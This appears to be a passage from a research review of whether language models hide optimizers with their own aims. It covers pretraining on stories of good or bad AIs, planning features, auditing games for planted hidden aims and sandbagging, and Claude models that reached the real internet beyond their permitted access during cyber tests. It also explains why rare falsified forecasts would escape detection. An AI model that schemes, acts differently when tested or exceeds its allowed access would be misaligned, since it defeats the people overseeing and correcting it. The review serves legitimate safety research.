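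The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain or keep power. In one, the model is designing its successor, and can make it follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had generated synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions based on articles, with nearly 3,000 of each kind per question, but none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

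They then gave all four models the same further training, on about two million example conversations and over a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices. The "after" figures are for models whose instructions described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
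|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Good AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. The effect carried over to the textbook questions and lasted through the later training and a further 730 million tokens of quiz questions and Python programming. Adding the examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

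The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. They raised the rate by six points on the article questions and by almost nothing on the others. After further training, the model trained on the most text about bad AIs made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Timing seems to matter. When the researchers added bad examples only in the last billion tokens before the further training, the rate on article questions rose to 74%, and was still 43% after that training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this pattern.

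### How much do the percentages mean?

Each question has only two options, so a model that guessed would make the harmful choice half the time. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to that, so they may reflect confusion about what an AI would do as much as an expectation that it would do harm. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to pick an answer because of its position. Each model came from a single training run, because repeating the runs cost too much.

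The good documents were also very similar to the test questions, and Tice and colleagues admit that this may be the main reason they worked. They also tried fiction, including old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the characters a kind and loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well. They suggest that most of the words in a novel are about other things, or that a small model can't apply the lesson of a story to a high-stakes decision.

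Good later training alone can achieve a similar result. The open model OLMo 2, which is about the same size and was trained on none of these documents, made harmful choices on 8% of the article questions when given the same instructions. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in many other situations.

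In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a larger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, with no safety training that might mask the effect.

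On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject at all may have helped, however the AIs in the documents behaved. The experiment used one model and a fairly small amount of added text, so a different mixture, or training on the text earlier, might still work better.

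The two studies suggest that how a predictor portrays an AI character depends partly on the AIs described in its training data, most clearly when the situation resembles the text. That supports the basic claim that a predictor can pass on the behaviour of agents in its data. But neither the 9% rate nor the 45% rate shows whether a network contains an optimizer with hidden aims of its own. Such an optimizer could use the good documents to learn which answers its developers want, and then choose the good action every time.

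Tice and colleagues suggest one way the two problems might be connected. A model that starts its later training with good tendencies may be less likely to pick up a bad aim early on and then protect it by pretending to behave. They haven't tested this, and their models were too small to show such behaviour.

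## Has anyone found an optimizer with its own aims in a trained predictor?

Because a hidden optimizer could pass a test of good behaviour, researchers have also looked inside networks for signs of planning, checked whether a model's forecasts lean towards outcomes it favours, and practised detecting bad tendencies that they had deliberately given to models. Even the closest results fall short of a clear case of an optimizer with its own aims. This is reassuring only to the extent that the methods could have detected one.

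### What would count

A convincing case would have three parts:

1. Something inside the network represents an objective.
2. The network selects its outputs for their effects on that objective. If researchers change the representation, the outputs should change to match.
3. The network gives worse predictions when doing so serves the objective.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defines agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. This definition covers the first two conditions. The third condition excludes harmless planners. It is also the hardest to observe, because a schemer would predict honestly almost all the time. Researchers would have to catch a rare lie or create a situation that provokes one.

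It also matters where the aim came from. If researchers deliberately put it there, they have shown that a network can have such an aim, but not that ordinary training produces one. An aim that develops while a model learns to carry out tasks is only weak evidence that pretraining would produce one.

### Planning the next few words

The best evidence for the first two conditions comes from studies of how language models choose words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and to write "an" instead of "a", a model must already have some representation of the word that will follow.

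Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, all further trained to follow instructions. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". To see how the models chose the article, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of one part of the model, using features that are mostly inactive and that ideally each respond to a single concept. In the 14-billion-weight model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article, and it activated other features that favoured "an".

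A feature can be active without affecting anything, so they also altered the planning features. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made it much better at this, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. These results meet a strict definition of planning, which requires a representation of a later word to cause that word and to shape the words leading up to it.

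The same models planned much less when they had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time; they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words had. The models mostly began the line without a plan and picked up the rhyme from the first line near the end. Some had features that prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

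Hanna and Ameisen based their approach on earlier work that found planning across a whole line of verse in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line about grabbing a carrot, a "rabbit" feature controlled both the rhyming word and the words before it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where such a plan is stored. They ran couplets through models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, and trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. The classifiers were more accurate on larger models. They then copied in the internal state from a run with a different rhyme, to see whether the model would switch to that rhyme.

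Only Gemma 3 27B did, switching to the new rhyme in 63% of attempts. Most of the effect passed through five of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the swap had almost no effect, although the classifiers could read the rhyme at the same position. Those models still relied on the rhyming word itself. So finding information about a future output inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it there, and a classifier that seemed to detect an objective would need the same kind of check.

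*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning much more widely, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ma and Rui, because a model could plan from information stored at the rhyming word without copying it to the line break.

None of these plans is an independent aim. A plan to write "accountant" makes the forecast more accurate, lasts for one sentence, and is replaced by a plan to write "biologist" when the prompt changes. The feature also seems to represent the word in general, rather than a goal of writing it. To be evidence of an independent aim, a feature would have to keep steering the text towards the same outcome across many unrelated prompts, even when another continuation was more probable.

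Pretraining may even discourage planning. If a network predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so the first mistake doesn't lead to a second. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own outputs, which have to continue from their mistakes, may be under more pressure to plan. They also think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, which would explain why the same model plans for an article but not for a couplet. A schemer would need a much more general ability to plan.

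### A coin that comes up heads

One experiment comes closer to meeting the third condition. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it gets. The task is to calculate a probability with dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's text.

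The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping which task went with heads, and the model systematically gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the liked task. The version with only pretraining usually gave each outcome about 50%.

If the coin is fair, this is a bad forecast. An even forecast has an expected log loss of 1 bit. Rescaled to sum to one, the model's probabilities are about 98.9% and 1.1%, which gives

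$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{0.989}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{0.011}\approx 3.2 \text{ bits}$$

The prediction also has an effect, because the word the model writes determines the task that follows. So a preference the model has learned distorts the prediction in the direction a consequentialist would choose.

But this doesn't show that the model chose the word for its effect. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations:

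- The network itself has acquired the preferences that developers trained into the assistant.
- It has learned to expect stories in which things go the way the assistant would like.
- The assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes, including the user's side of a conversation.

Only the first explanation would come close to an optimizer in the network, and even its preferences would be the ones training taught the assistant rather than a separate, hidden set. The experiment could distinguish these explanations better if it included cases where the word "heads" made the disliked task less likely in the story but more likely in reality.

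The result is mildly reassuring about pretraining. Changing what depended on the coin, while keeping the evidence about the coin the same, usually made little difference to the pretrained model's forecast. This is the right kind of test for a predictor that might be steering. However, the experimenters chose tasks according to the later model's preferences, so the test could easily miss an aim unrelated to those preferences, or one that would only show up in a more important decision.

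### The characters and the network that writes them

The coin experiment is part of a wider debate about where a language model's aims are, if it has any. Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, each with their own goals. Later training mainly selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", which users then talk to. If this account is complete, making the system safe means giving the Assistant good aims. Otherwise, a network with different aims could still produce a well-meaning Assistant.

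Marks and colleagues describe several pictures of the relationship.

| Picture | Where the aims are | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters, which the network simulates | Yes |
| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses which character to produce | Not quite |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | In the network, which plays the Assistant for reasons of its own | No |
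| Actor | In another character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor stays in character |
| Author or narrative | In an implied author, or in a plot that may turn the Assistant bad | No |

Only the shoggoth picture matches an inner optimizer. The actor and the author could also distort the Assistant's behavior, but they would come from the network's knowledge of human characters and stories, so their motives would probably be easier to recognize.

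Much of the evidence supports the basic idea of a selected character. Features found in a pretrained model mostly represent the same concepts after further training. Work summarized by Anthropic maps the characters that several open models can produce in a space of neural activity patterns, and locates the Assistant in that space. Marks and colleagues report that the main direction separating the Assistant from other characters already exists in the pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

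Other observations count against a strong version of the shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. In most such cases, the further-trained model looked no more purposeful than a pretrained one, though we might expect a network with its own goals to pursue them outside conversations too. A network that was waiting for an opportunity to pursue its goals could also behave this way, so this is weaker evidence against that kind of network than against one that always pursues its goals.

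The view that these models are still pure predictors has problems too. One is the biased coin. Another is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, even though the list wasn't part of a conversation. Researchers have also found some features that exist only after the later training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

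With the router, a network could mislead people even if none of the characters it writes as is lying. Suppose a pretrained model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever somebody mentions those Olympics. In the second case, Bob doesn't know about them, so a detector that looks for a lying character would find nothing. Marks and colleagues expect the "goals" of a simple router to be easy to predict from its training, so an aim in a router is much less worrying than one in a shoggoth.

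Marks and colleagues are unsure which picture is right and don't think the evidence settles it. One argument for the operating system picture is that training tends to reuse what a network already has, so if a network can already imitate goal-directed people, training is less likely to give it separate goals. But networks that learned chess and Go from random starting weights became goal-directed without any characters to imitate, so longer training on tasks might produce something similar in a language model. Developers greatly expanded training on tasks during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had no impression that characters had become a worse guide to what models do.

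A model's confession to a secret goal is also poor evidence that it has one. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, but paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover. The simplest explanation is that the model was continuing a text about an AI with a secret goal and filled in a typical one.

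### Aims that researchers plant

Researchers can test whether auditors would recognize a hidden aim by giving a model one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a concealed tendency, and another team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. Researchers have used such audits to study hidden objectives, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies them to models that deliberately underperform. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can measure how often a method fails, which is impossible with a natural case that nobody has found.

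Researchers can fairly easily train a conditional tendency into a model. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain annotations to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This tendency is harmless, but a schemer's behaviour would depend on the same distinction between tests and real use.

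Researchers have also traced an induced tendency inside a network. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that narrow harmful training can cause. They found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active. The behaviour got worse when they strengthened this feature and improved when they suppressed it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. So the training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from people's writing, which gave the researchers a recognizable concept to look for.

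An aim that developed during pretraining could be much harder to find than a planted one, because it might be mixed up with thousands of useful skills. Researchers usually plant something they can describe in a sentence, and they train it in over a short period. Players in an auditing game also have reason to expect there is something to find.

This limits what a clean audit can establish, because the game measures how often auditors find planted aims, and we need to know how often they would find natural ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that auditors find 90% of planted aims with no false alarms. If they would find natural aims just as often, a clean audit should lower that chance to about 1%. If they would find only 20% of natural aims, it should lower it only to about 8%.

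Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that the company's models don't have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment. One is experience with deliberately bad training, from which the report concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The others are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the particular training that the current models received, and direct tests of their alignment. According to the report, the four reasons together make such misalignment very unlikely.

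Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. If earlier models had aims too subtle to notice, Anthropic's experience with them would have been just as good, and the direct tests would have missed those aims too.

### How much could anyone have seen?

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed this case for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the methods behind their own judgement would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's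 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

These models have been trained heavily on tasks, so the review isn't about pure predictors. But it does show that a reassuring record can prove little, even for some of the most closely studied models. Anthropic itself lists similar limits, saying that its models might act covertly better or recognize tests more often than it believes, or might misbehave only in situations that are hard to find.

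A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had raised a possibility closer to inner optimizers, that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, in a way that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious. METR thought this unlikely. Inspecting a model's written reasoning can rule out less when the model can do longer tasks without it.

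Searching records of what models have done can find bad behaviour if it leaves a visible trace. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

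The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is a serious fault in a model trained on tasks, but the goal in each case seems to have been the one the testers had set. The incidents therefore aren't evidence that the models had aims of their own, let alone aims that arose in pretraining.

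A falsified forecast would be much harder to find than a break-in. An intrusion leaves web addresses and commands that a program can search for, but a falsified forecast looks like any other wrong prediction. Suppose a network falsified one prediction in every billion tokens, giving a probability of 1% to a token it had computed to be nearly certain. This would raise its average loss by less than a hundred-millionth of a bit per token, far too little for its developers to notice. Even if it falsified a prediction on one prompt in a million, a test with 100,000 randomly chosen prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including one of those prompts.

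Looking inside the network might avoid this problem, because an aim could be present even when it doesn't affect the output. But current methods work best when researchers already know what to look for. Hanna and Ameisen trace the causes of one chosen word, and they point out that a hidden goal might never show up in any single word that researchers could trace. Researchers could instead trace the causes of a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion, but few have tried. The transcoders Hanna and Ameisen used cover models with up to 14 billion weights, and similar tools for large open models are scarce.

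Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later. If so, researchers would mostly find the inherited features and could wrongly conclude that there were no others.

The methods would probably have revealed a crude aim that was active most of the time, because it would distort many forecasts and its features would keep appearing in unrelated texts. They would probably have missed an aim that affected only a few important predictions. The argument about malign predictors concerns this second kind, so the lack of a clear case should only slightly lower our estimate of its probability. The theoretical obstacles to such an optimizer forming during pretraining are a stronger reason for doubt.
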